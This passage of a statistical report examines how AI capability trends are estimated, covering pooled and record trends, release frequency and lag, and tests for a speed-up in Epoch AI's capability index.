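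| Claude Sonnet | 130.0 (June) | 142.3 (May) | 155.9 (June) | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 122.5 (May) | 142.3 (May) | 154.4 (May) | 20.0 | 12.2 |

Improvement sped up slightly for Opus, slowed slightly for Sonnet and slowed a lot for Flash. The mix of models may therefore not fully explain the slowdown in the pooled trend, because at least one cheap product line improved more slowly after an exceptional year.

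A series limited to one model tier has few points, so its rates depend heavily on where it starts. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 119.8 in February 2024, less than four months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0. Starting from the older model raises Sonnet's first rate from 13.4 to 18.3 points a year and turns a slight slowdown into a marked one.

Companies also redefine their tiers. Anthropic set the June 2026 record with Claude Fable 5, a model under a new name, twelve days after it released Claude Opus 4.8. A series that follows only Opus or Sonnet misses any gain from a tier added above them.

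### Adjusting for company and size

A regression can keep all the models and give each company its own starting level:

scoreᵢ = a + b·dᵢ + company effect + eᵢ

The slope b now measures improvement within companies, so a weak newcomer no longer pulls the line down just by entering. For the six invented models of Alder and Birch, this slope is 12.4 points a year, compared with 13.0 for the simple pooled line. It is a weighted average of Alder's slope of 7 and Birch's slope of 27. Alder gets 73% of the weight because its release dates are more spread out, not because it is more important.

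Mertens and colleagues adjust for computing power as well. They explain each model's log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by the computation used in training, the company and the release period. The period effect measures how much better later models are at the same computation. Dividing it by the effect of a tenfold increase in computation turns it into an equivalent factor:

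10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

By this estimate, a model from early in the data would have needed 7.5 times the computation to match a late one.

The factor depends strongly on which models are included. Applying the same formula to the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report for other samples gives 2.2 for models from major developers, 1.7 for the half of those models trained with less computation, and 51 for the half trained with more. The estimates of 2.2 and 1.7 are uncertain enough to be consistent with no progress.

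The period effect also does not measure how fast the frontier moves, because adjusting for computation removes the progress from bigger training runs. That was most of the progress at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the two ends of the data, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Greater computation contributed 2.9 and the period effect 0.7, while other factors partly offset these gains.

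Holding size fixed similarly measures how much models that fit on the same hardware have improved. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% on a hard mathematics test, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Adjusting for size or computation is hardest for the leading closed models because their developers rarely publish either figure, and Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for many of them.

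### Aiming at a high percentile

Quantile regression also keeps every model, but it fits a line near the top of the scores instead of through the middle. For a chosen percentile τ, each model adds a penalty that depends on r, its score minus the line:

penalty = τ·r if r is positive, and (1 − τ)·|r| if r is negative

With τ = 0.9, a model one point above the line adds 0.9 to the total, and a model one point below adds 0.1. The total is smallest when about 10% of the models lie above the line.

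Zhang and colleagues use the 98th percentile, plotted against training computation rather than date. They prefer it to the maximum because testing more models doesn't in itself raise a percentile of the underlying distribution.

A percentile line can also be tested on new models, since about 2% of them should beat the 98th-percentile line if it still holds. Zhang and colleagues fitted lines to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On the hard mathematics test, more new models than expected beat the line in the earliest comparison, a sign that the attainable score had risen.

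But a high percentile still depends on the mix of models. Removing the 13 small models of early 2023 raises that half-year's 90th percentile from 114.4 to 122.3. Removing the small models of 2024 as well cuts the first yearly gain from 12.8 points to 5.9. Quantile regression protects against the effect of drawing more models from the same population, but not against a change in the population, such as small models leaving the table.

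It also needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues had thousands of models. Among the 41 models of early 2026, the 90th percentile is the fifth-best score, and the 98th falls between the best and second-best, so luck affects it nearly as much as it affects the maximum.

### When to use the pooled trend

The pooled trend is the right choice for questions about the typical model. A regulator whose rules cover hundreds of models may care more about the typical one than the best. A researcher who studies how quickly abilities spread from the leading companies to everyone else may too, because the shrinking gap between the average and the record is what they want to measure.

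Even then, the analyst needs a list compiled by the same rule throughout. To measure what people use, the analyst should weight each model by its number of users. If the mix of models on the list has changed, the analyst can hold each group's share fixed, as with the Chinese models above, or include only models of a certain size or from certain companies.

Restricting the pool of models by score is riskier. If it included only models within ten points of the record, for example, each new record would push out the weakest models and raise the pool's scores. The pool's trend would agree with the frontier's by construction, so it could not serve as a check on the frontier trend.

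## How release frequency changes the trend

Record trends and pooled trends both depend on release dates, which companies choose largely for commercial reasons. Companies have also changed how often they release models. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then less than 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. More frequent releases can steepen a fitted trend for a while even if the pace of research stays the same.

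### From flagships to versions

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 13 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) reported on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On average, a new version appeared every eight weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 448 days after it released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. In the next 428 days it released six more Opus models: 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. It started the Claude Fable line in June 2026 with version 5, and Google Cloud customers could use version 5.2 from 9 November, according to the company's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

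Google released often in summer 2026 without setting any records. It released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 19 May and 2 September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Epoch AI's table has scores for the first three, all at least five points below the record at the time. Google released no new model in its larger Pro line during this period, because Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its announced June date. Releases of Google's top models sped up in the autumn. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. Neon followed Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen.

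The next table counts the days on which each company released at least one closed model that Epoch AI had scored by 1 September 2026. Each year runs from September to August.

| Company | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Google | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 23 | 27 |

Most of the increase in release frequency came in 2024–25. In the last year, only Anthropic released models more often than before. Tunguz, an investor who analysed the Artificial Analysis catalogue in 2026, found no upward trend in major labs' monthly releases since November 2025. An analyst who attributes a recent acceleration to release frequency should therefore check that the frequency rose in the same months.

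Releases have become more frequent partly for technical reasons. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher, told Fast Company Middle East that companies can give an existing model more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or reasoning time instead of training a new one from scratch, and he compared the results to software patches. Frequent releases are also a goal at Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that the company was aiming for them "almost at a monthly cadence", as 9to5Google reported.

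### Waiting for the next release

Suppose the best model that companies could release improves by b points a year, and they release one every D years. On release day the public record equals the best model they have. The record then stays flat while their work continues, so just before the next release it is bD points behind. On average it trails by half as much:

average shortfall = bD/2

| Gap between releases | Average shortfall at 15 points a year |
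|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 |
| 6 months | 3.8 |
| 3 months | 1.9 |
| 6 weeks | 0.9 |
| 1 week | 0.1 |

Shortening the gap between releases from six months to six weeks raises the average record by 2.9 points. If the gap shortens gradually over one year, the carried-forward record gains 17.9 points that year instead of 15, a speed-up ratio of 1.19. The slope then returns to 15 points per year.

The gain cannot be repeated for long, since releasing weekly instead of every six weeks would add only another 0.7 points. Segreto likewise argues in *The Release Clock* that companies can switch only once from annual flagships to small, frequent updates.

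The shape of the fitted line also affects how much of the 2.9 points ends up in the speed-up ratio. Suppose the gaps between releases shorten suddenly, with two years of data on each side, and the analyst fits two lines that must meet at that date. The best fit makes both lines about 1.1 points a year too steep, so the ratio stays at 1. If the lines don't have to meet, the fit can represent the gain as a jump without changing either slope. Gradual shortening is harder to detect because it looks like a steeper slope under either method.

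This affects series that carry the record forward between releases. It doesn't affect a line fitted only to record releases, because each of those points lies at the start of a flat stretch, where the shortfall is zero. The shortfall also isn't an error if the goal is to measure what the public can use. People who wait six months for a new model work with an older one in the meantime, so more frequent releases help them, but this one-time benefit doesn't mean that research is faster.

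Release frequency has a small effect on the trend in the ECI data. Between o1-mini, in September 2024, and o3-pro, in June 2025, the carried-forward record was on average 1.6 points below a line that interpolates between records. Between o3-pro and Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it was on average 0.9 points below. The gap shrank by 0.7 points over about ten months, which added roughly 0.8 points a year to a slope of about 14 points a year.

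### Waiting for the first release

Shorter gaps between releases don't necessarily mean that each model comes out sooner after the company has built it. That delay is the release lag, L. If the best internal model improves steadily by b points a year, the public can use today what the company had L years ago:

public score = a + b(t − L)

When L is constant, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one. When L changes, the slope is

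public slope = b(1 − dL/dt)

where dL/dt is the change in the lag per year. Suppose a company cuts its lag from six months to two over a year. Then dL/dt is −1/3 and the public slope is 1.33b, or 20 points a year instead of 15. If the lag grows from two months back to six, the slope falls to 0.67b, or 10 points a year. Withholding a strong model has the same effect, as when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which it positioned as a step between Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026).

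Fitting a line only to releases that set a record does not avoid this problem, because each point is still a release and a longer lag moves it further to the right.

The lag and the gap between releases add up. On average, a carried-forward public record trails the best internal model by

b(L + D/2)

Suppose a company's internal models improve by 15 points a year. If it releases a model every six months, each after a six-month lag, its latest public model trails its best internal model by an average of 11.3 points. With a two-month lag and a release every six weeks, the average difference is 3.4 points. A company that made both changes within one year would appear to improve by 22.9 points that year instead of 15, or 1.53 times as much, even though the pace of its research hadn't changed.

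However, the lag cannot fall below zero, so a company that starts with a six-month lag can gain at most 7.5 points by removing it. Shrinking lags may explain some of the difference between Epoch AI's two slopes, 6.4 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14.2 for reasoning models, but they can't explain most of it. If internal progress had stayed at 6.4 points a year, the lag would have had to shrink by about 2.1 years between September 2024 and June 2026 to produce the steeper slope. OpenAI would then have had a model as good as o1-mini by August 2022 at the latest, seven months before it released the much weaker GPT-4.

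Outsiders seldom know the full lag, but they can sometimes see part of it. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date, 117 days later. At 15 points a year, that delay corresponds to 4.8 points. If o3 were dated to December, it would come three days after o1 in the list of records, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have set a record. The slope for reasoning models would fall from 14.2 to 13.1 points a year.

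Changing the date of just one model changes the slope by about 8%. This is a rough check, because it assumes that the model OpenAI presented in December was already as good as the one it released in April, and it leaves the other models at their release dates.

A model can have more than one release date. Artificial Analysis' *Articles* page lists its report on Gemini 4 Argon under 30 September 2026, while Google's API change log dates the model's general availability to 13 October. A two-week difference hardly affects a two-year trend, but it matters more when measuring the gaps between Google's autumn models, since Carbon became generally available on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

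### Busy periods count more

Least squares gives every data point the same weight. When each data point is a release, a month with three releases counts three times as much as a month with one, and a year with few releases may hardly count.

GPT-4's long lead is the clearest example of how release frequency affects the trend. GPT-4 held the record for nearly half of the 716 days that Epoch's line for non-reasoning models covers, and Claude 3 Opus then raised the record by only 0.3 points. But only two of the line's ten data points mark the start and end of that lead, and the other eight fall in the faster period that followed.

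To give each day equal weight, an analyst can interpolate between the records and fit a line to the daily values. This lowers the slope for non-reasoning models from 6.4 points a year to 5.7. The slope for reasoning models, whose records are spaced more evenly, falls only from 14.2 to 13.9. The ratio between the slopes rises from 2.2 to 2.4. In this case the correction strengthens the evidence for acceleration, because unweighted least squares had given too little weight to the slowest period. Epoch AI's own interpolation check left its main conclusions unchanged.

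The same problem arises when an analyst compares curves by how well they predict later models. If the analyst averages the errors over releases, a curve that fits a spring with many releases can score better than one that fits the rest of the year. Epoch AI therefore calculates the errors both per release and per day.

Frequent releases can also make a trend look more certain than it is, because several similar versions of one base model count as separate data points. Weighting by time doesn't solve this, since the versions may be spread over half a year.

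### Smaller steps

If progress is steady at b points a year and releases are D years apart, each release improves on the last by bD points. At 15 points a year, that is 7.5 points for releases six months apart and about 1.7 points for releases six weeks apart. The six-week series looks smoother, although both rise at the same rate.

Anthropic's Opus models are close to a natural experiment on release frequency. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, the score rose 16.5 points in a single step over 448 days. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5, it rose 18.6 points over 428 days, in six steps that averaged 3.1 points. Two of those steps were smaller than 1.5 points. The yearly gain went up slightly, but someone who judged Anthropic's progress by how much each new Opus improved on the last would have concluded that it had slowed sharply.

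Gemini 4 Neon is a similar case. It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, just one point above Carbon. But some releases are meant mainly to improve price or speed. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost, and Artificial Analysis found that it took about 40% less time per task than Carbon. A capability trend doesn't include these gains. Frequent releases can also bring larger gains in capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher on the same index than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier.

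Small steps are also harder to tell from measurement error. Suppose every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as GPT-5.5 Pro's interval implies. If a new model beats the old record by 2.7 points, the chance that the old model is actually better is about one in seven, and if it wins by 1.9 points, the chance is nearly one in four.

Release frequency affects estimates of how quickly the leading model changes. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, but it counted any increase in the score as a new lead. Among the reasoning models in its September table, the median gap between records is 52 days. If a model must beat the last counted record by at least two points, only 8 of the 13 records remain and the median gap rises to 96 days. Tunguz found a similar median gap of about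 3.5 months between increases of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis index.

Dropping the five small records leaves the fitted slope almost unchanged, at 14.2 points a year. These records add points to the frontier and make the line look smoother.

### Step sizes in the ECI records

The yearly rate is the average step size multiplied by the number of steps per year. If companies divide the same progress into more releases, the steps shrink as fast as their number grows, and the rate stays the same. The table shows this calculation for the records in Epoch AI's September data.

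| Period | Steps | Days | Average gap, days | Average step, points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (non-reasoning) | 9 | 716 | 80 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| o1-mini to o3-pro | 4 | 271 | 68 | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| o3-pro to Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 364 | 46 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Between the two periods for reasoning models, the time between releases fell by a third and the improvement per release fell by nearly a third, so the yearly rate of progress barely changed. On these figures, companies spread about the same amount of progress per year over more releases after mid-2025.

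Over both reasoning periods together, a new record came every 53 days on average and improved on the last by an average of 2.2 points. Records came 1.5 times as often as among non-reasoning models, and the average improvement was 1.7 times as large. More frequent releases alone would have made the improvements smaller. A shrinking release lag could have made them larger, but as calculated above, the lag would have had to shrink by about two years to explain the increase.

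The two later rates are nearly equal, but this result depends heavily on a few models at the ends of the periods. More than half of the gain from o1-mini to o3-pro came in the first step, when o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0 points. Starting from o1 instead lowers the rate for that period from 14.7 points a year to 10.1 and the average step from 2.7 points to 1.6. With that change, the rate rises by half in the later period, and the average step gets slightly larger instead of smaller.

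One argument for starting from o1 is that o1-mini was the small model of its family. But o1-mini held the record for 96 days, and leaving it out ignores the first big gain from reasoning models.

The rate for the last period also depends on which model set the last record. Epoch AI's data from earlier in the summer put Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so Claude Fable 5 didn't count as a record. Ending the period with GPT-5.5 Pro raises the rate from 15.0 to 16.4 points a year.

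Moving the dividing line between the periods has less effect. With the line at GPT-5 instead of o3-pro, the rates are 14.8 points a year in the first period and 14.9 in the second, and the average steps are 2.7 and 1.8 points. The drop in the average gap is the most robust result, since it appears even when the first period starts from o1.

### Comparing the corrections

Analysts can correct for release frequency in several ways. Each deals with some of the effects and not others.

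| Correction | Shortfall between releases | Changing release lag | Extra weight for busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolate daily between records | Removes | Leaves | Removes |
| Weight each record by the time around it | Does not arise | Leaves | Removes |
| Sample the record on fixed dates | Leaves | Leaves | Removes |
| Date models by the end of training | Leaves | Removes | Leaves |

The next table gives the slope for reasoning models under the rules that public data allow.

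| Data rule | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Record releases, equal weights | 14.2 |
| Record releases, weighted by time | 13.9 |
| Daily, interpolated | 13.9 |
| Daily, carried forward | 14.7 |
| Quarterly, first day of the quarter | 14.0 |
| Quarterly, middle of the quarter | 14.5 |

The carried-forward series is the steepest, as expected from the shrinking shortfall, but the slopes differ by at most 0.8 points a year, about 6% of the slope. For this period, the choice among these rules affects the slope less than the date used for o3.

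Time weighting weights each record by half the time between the previous record and the next. It keeps the original scores and dates, which makes it easy to check, and it gives almost the same slope as interpolation. But a model that sets a record after a long wait gets a large weight, so an error in its score affects the slope more.

Sampling on fixed dates is the simplest rule to explain and weights every quarter equally, but the result depends on the dates chosen. A sample taken on 15 November 2025 misses Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8-point improvement by three days. An analyst who samples quarterly should try several starting dates and report the range of results.

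Only dating models by the end of training corrects for the release lag, and companies rarely publish that date. The end of training has also become harder to define. Where a company keeps training the same base model and releases it several times, as Longpre describes, the original training may have ended many months before the version that Epoch AI tested existed. The useful date is when the tested version was finished. Using these dates for only some companies can mislead. If an analyst dates one company's models four months earlier but leaves its rivals' dates unchanged, the order of the records changes for reasons unrelated to capability.

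Interpolation and reliable end-of-training dates would together remove all three distortions in the table, but a growing number of candidates would still push the record up.

Interpolation also can't fill in the days since the latest record, because it needs the next record to do so. The flat stretch after Claude Fable 5 lasted until September 2026, when two models set new records. In the September scores on Epoch AI's *Models* page, an Anthropic model released on 1 September has 164 points and an OpenAI model released on 3 September has 166. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data that ended in June, had reached 165.3 by then.

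## Fitting a change of pace and testing it under different data rules

To estimate a speed-up from a list of dated scores, an analyst has to choose which curves to fit and how to compare them. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its index in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. Each time it found that progress had sped up in 2024, but the three analyses used different data and tests, and their estimates of the size of the change differ.

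### Searching for a break

The December analysis produced the speed-up ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI tested its 5,000 candidate dates for the break only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the data. It assumed that no break lay near the ends, where one or two models would determine a whole slope.

Two joined lines can never fit worse than one straight line, because they become a straight line when both slopes are equal. The better fit is therefore no evidence of a break by itself. Statisticians handle this with scores that reward a close fit and charge for every extra quantity the analyst estimates. Epoch used two of them:

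AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of estimated quantities. k is 2 for a straight line (a level and a slope) and 4 for the joined lines (a level, two slopes and the date of the break). Lower scores are better.

| | Straight line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

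Raising e to half the difference in AIC gives an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break. BIC, which penalises each fitted parameter more heavily, gives 5.7.

Epoch then drew 2,000 new sets of 17 points at random from the original 17, with repeats allowed. The joined lines had the lower AIC in 90% of these sets and the lower BIC in about 80%. This test slightly favors the joined lines, which are the more flexible curve, because each set has only 11 different points on average while both formulas still use a count of 17.

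Epoch used a similar method to put 90% intervals on its estimates. The intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the early slope, 13 to 18 for the later slope, 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio, and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date of the break. The interval for the ratio is entirely above 1, but this doesn't test whether a break exists, because the search always picks the most favourable date, even in data from a steady trend.

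### What 17 points can establish

Only six of the 17 records came before the break. Four of them came within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022, and the other two are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The early slope therefore depends mostly on the difference between the first four models and the two later ones.

The scores in the cluster are imprecise. They range from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher to 118.6 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and their 90% intervals are 18 to 33 points wide. Epoch AI advised caution in its newsletter with any score from before 2023. The next table shows the two lines refitted with small changes to the data, with the break held at 8 April 2024.

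| Data | Early slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 records | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Without Gopher | 7.3 | 15.6 | 2.13 |
| Without GPT-3.5, so that Chinchilla and PaLM become records | 8.8 | 15.5 | 1.75 |
| Starting from GPT-3.5 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.60 |
| With the later scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro's two versions, which remove it from the records | 8.0 | 15.9 | 1.99 |

The later slope hardly changes, while the early slope varies by a factor of two. So the 17 points support the claim that the record rose faster after early 2024 than before, and they give a fairly precise estimate of the later pace. But they don't determine whether progress became 1.75 or 3.6 times as fast.

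The sample is also too small for the ordinary AIC, which assumes a large one. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to each score, which is 0.9 for the straight line and 3.3 for the joined lines. This cuts the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4. Even that is probably too high, since searching thousands of dates makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance.

### A jump, a bend or a curve

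Progress can depart from a straight line in several ways. The record can jump once and then continue at its old pace:

score = a + b·t, plus J from the date τ onwards

It can bend, so that the slope changes at τ and stays changed, as in the joined lines. Or it can follow a smooth curve with no break at all, such as

score = a + b·t + c·t²

where the pace rises a little every day. The differences matter most for forecasts. After a jump the old pace returns, after a bend the new pace continues, and on an upward curve the pace keeps rising.

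In December, Epoch compared the bend only with a straight line and left a smooth exponential for later work. The table below adds a jump and a quadratic curve, fitted to the same 17 records. The jump is set at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

| Shape | Quantities | AIC | Corrected AIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 156.9 |
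| Jump | 3 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 156.0 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 162.9 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 163.4 |

A jump of 7.1 points, with steady growth of 8.8 points a year before and after it, fit the data available in December 2025 about as well as an acceleration did. Counting the jump's date as an estimated parameter adds 2 to that model's AIC, which is still well below the straight line's.

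When extended to later releases, the joined lines and the quadratic both came within a point of Claude Fable 5's record of 162.5, while the jump and the straight line were about six points too low. The two accurate forecasts are better evidence of a lasting acceleration than anything in the original fit. They don't show whether the change of pace was sudden or gradual, because they had barely diverged by then.

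Joined lines also tend to misdate a jump. Suppose the record rises by a steady 10 points a year for four years, with a single 5-point jump in the middle. One best-fitting pair of joined lines has its break a year before the jump, with slopes of 10 and then 12.2, a ratio of 1.22. Another pair fits exactly as well, with its break a year after the jump and slopes of 12.2 and then 10, so whether the analyst reported an acceleration or a slowdown would depend on random noise.

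Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models and to a growing focus on reinforcement learning, but the break in its December result falls five months before the first reasoning models came out, and even the 90% interval ends before then. This may be because the fitted lines have to meet. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, the lines can only account for the jump by bending early.

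### Eight curves and a forecasting test

In April 2026 Epoch AI widened the comparison to eight curves.

| Curve | What it allows the pace to do |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stay constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Jump and change slope |
| A straight line or one with a single break, whichever has the lower BIC | Change once, or not at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rise, but ever more slowly |
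| Quadratic | Rise by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rise at a rate set by its exponent |
| Exponential | Rise by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Rise without limit by a fixed date |

For a rising series, the five smooth curves can only speed up or stay nearly straight. None of the candidates could show a gradual slowdown, although the second and third curves could have shown a sudden one.

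Epoch fitted these curves to four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch's staff built from models' answers to individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

Instead of AIC, Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date and measured how far the forecasts missed everything in the following months. Then it added one observation to the data and repeated the exercise. For the ECI, the first of these expanding windows ended in June 2024. The error is

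√(average of (actual score − forecast)²)

and the main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead, a horizon that Epoch chose in advance. The test punishes flexible curves without any formula for counting parameters, because a curve that bends to fit old noise will usually miss new data.

For example, one step of such a test uses the overall records in Epoch's September scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, to forecast the four records set in the next six months.

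| Record | Actual score | One straight line | Quadratic | Line through reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 155.2 | 159.6 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.2 | 161.3 | 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 157.9 | 164.5 | 159.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.5 | 167.6 | 160.7 |
| Error | | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The straight line's forecasts are too low and the quadratic's are too high. The quadratic did far better in the previous comparison, where it was fitted to data starting in December 2021. Starting at GPT-4 instead puts the slowest year at the beginning of the series, which makes the curve bend more sharply and overshoot.

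Epoch checked its rankings by leaving out small parts of the data. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

The separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several of the smooth upward curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

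The separate lines benefit from hindsight, even in this test. Epoch made its forecasts from old data, but it chose the candidate curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. An analyst in June 2024 would have had no reason to plan a second line starting that September.

### The exception and the four data rules

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like these. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect anything but a large break.

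The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on huge numbers of problems because computers can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks depend on the models they measure, so a shared flaw in measurement could produce the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon. In that case, agreement between the two wouldn't confirm that the acceleration is real. METR partly addresses this by using human working times, which don't depend on models' scores. But METR still had to choose the tasks, and both measures favour the kind of work companies train their models on. If the acceleration is real but limited to such work, we would expect the straight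 line seen on WeirdML V2.

Epoch repeated the whole exercise under its four data rules, and its main conclusions held under each of them.

Comparing these rules is a limited check, because record releases, the daily maximum and daily interpolation all use the same record-setting models and differ only in how they fill the days between them. Named releases add models that missed the record, but only numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No rule includes every released model. A cheap model from Alibaba or a small one from Meta enters only if it sets a record, which it almost never does. The April result is therefore robust for the best models and the leading companies' main products, but it doesn't show whether progress also sped up for the typical model.

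### Separate lines for reasoning models

For its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI kept the curve that had forecast best and fitted it to newer data, which gave slopes of 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for non-reasoning models.

These two lines don't have to meet, unlike the joined lines of December. On 12 September 2024 the line for other models stood at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models started at 137.3. That jump of 4.7 points equals nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the reasoning line was 18 points above an extension of the line for other models. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope for the rest. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, which again suggests why a search for joined lines would find a break well before the first reasoning models.

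A jump alone no longer fits. Giving both classes the same slope, with a jump between them, triples the squared error.

The later, steeper line is well supported, with 13 records spread fairly evenly over 21 months. The earlier slope depends on where the line starts and which models it includes. The next table compares different choices for both, with the later slope fixed at 14.2.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Ratio |
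|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, non-reasoning models only (Epoch's choice) | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Starting from GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Starting from LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| Starting from Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| Adding Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| One frontier for all models, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.2 |

Epoch's standard index contains no models from before 2023, so its first record would be LLaMA-65B, a Meta model from February 2023 with 109.7 points. GPT-3.5 had scored about nine points more a year earlier, so LLaMA-65B would count as a record only because the data start so late. OpenAI released GPT-4 eighteen days after LLaMA-65B, and the 16-point gap between them would look like extremely fast progress. Epoch avoids this by starting at GPT-4, which it considers the first real frontier model in the data.

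That decision is sensible, but it puts the longest pause in the series at the beginning. Starting from Claude 3 Opus instead gives an earlier trend of 10.8 points a year, and most of the change in September 2024 then looks like a jump. Whether the pace more than doubled or rose by a third depends largely on whether GPT-4's long lead counts as normal progress. A company that trains a much larger model than anyone else will be ahead for a while, so there is a case for starting before GPT-4 and averaging over both the leap to it and the pause after it. The row that starts from GPT-3.5 does this, but its figure of 5.9 is approximate because GPT-3.5's score comes from the December edition of the index.

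Epoch's choice to give each class its own frontier matters even more, and it makes the acceleration look smaller than a single frontier would. Five of the ten records on the earlier line, from Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, came out when a reasoning model already had a higher score. With a single frontier for all models, the earlier line ends at Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and its slope drops to 2.3 points a year.

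A single frontier describes what users could get, which barely improved between March 2023 and mid-2024, while separate frontiers compare two ways of building models. But competition from reasoning models may have changed how much effort companies put into non-reasoning models, so the slope of 6.4 isn't necessarily the pace the industry would have kept up without reasoning models.

The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also approximate. Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model "for simplicity". That includes Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, which answers without a separate reasoning phase. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, three points more than GPT-4.5, and adding it to the earlier line raises the slope to 7.0.

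### How often the search raises a false alarm

Real data contain only one history, so researchers can't use them to measure how often a search for breaks gives the wrong result. Ho and colleagues therefore tested one on simulated data, where they knew the true pace of progress. In a typical run, 600 models come out at random dates over ten years, and each has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The models' true capability rises steadily, with some random variation, and in some runs the pace at least doubles at a fixed date. They estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores alone, fitted two joined lines to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

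With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the search detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

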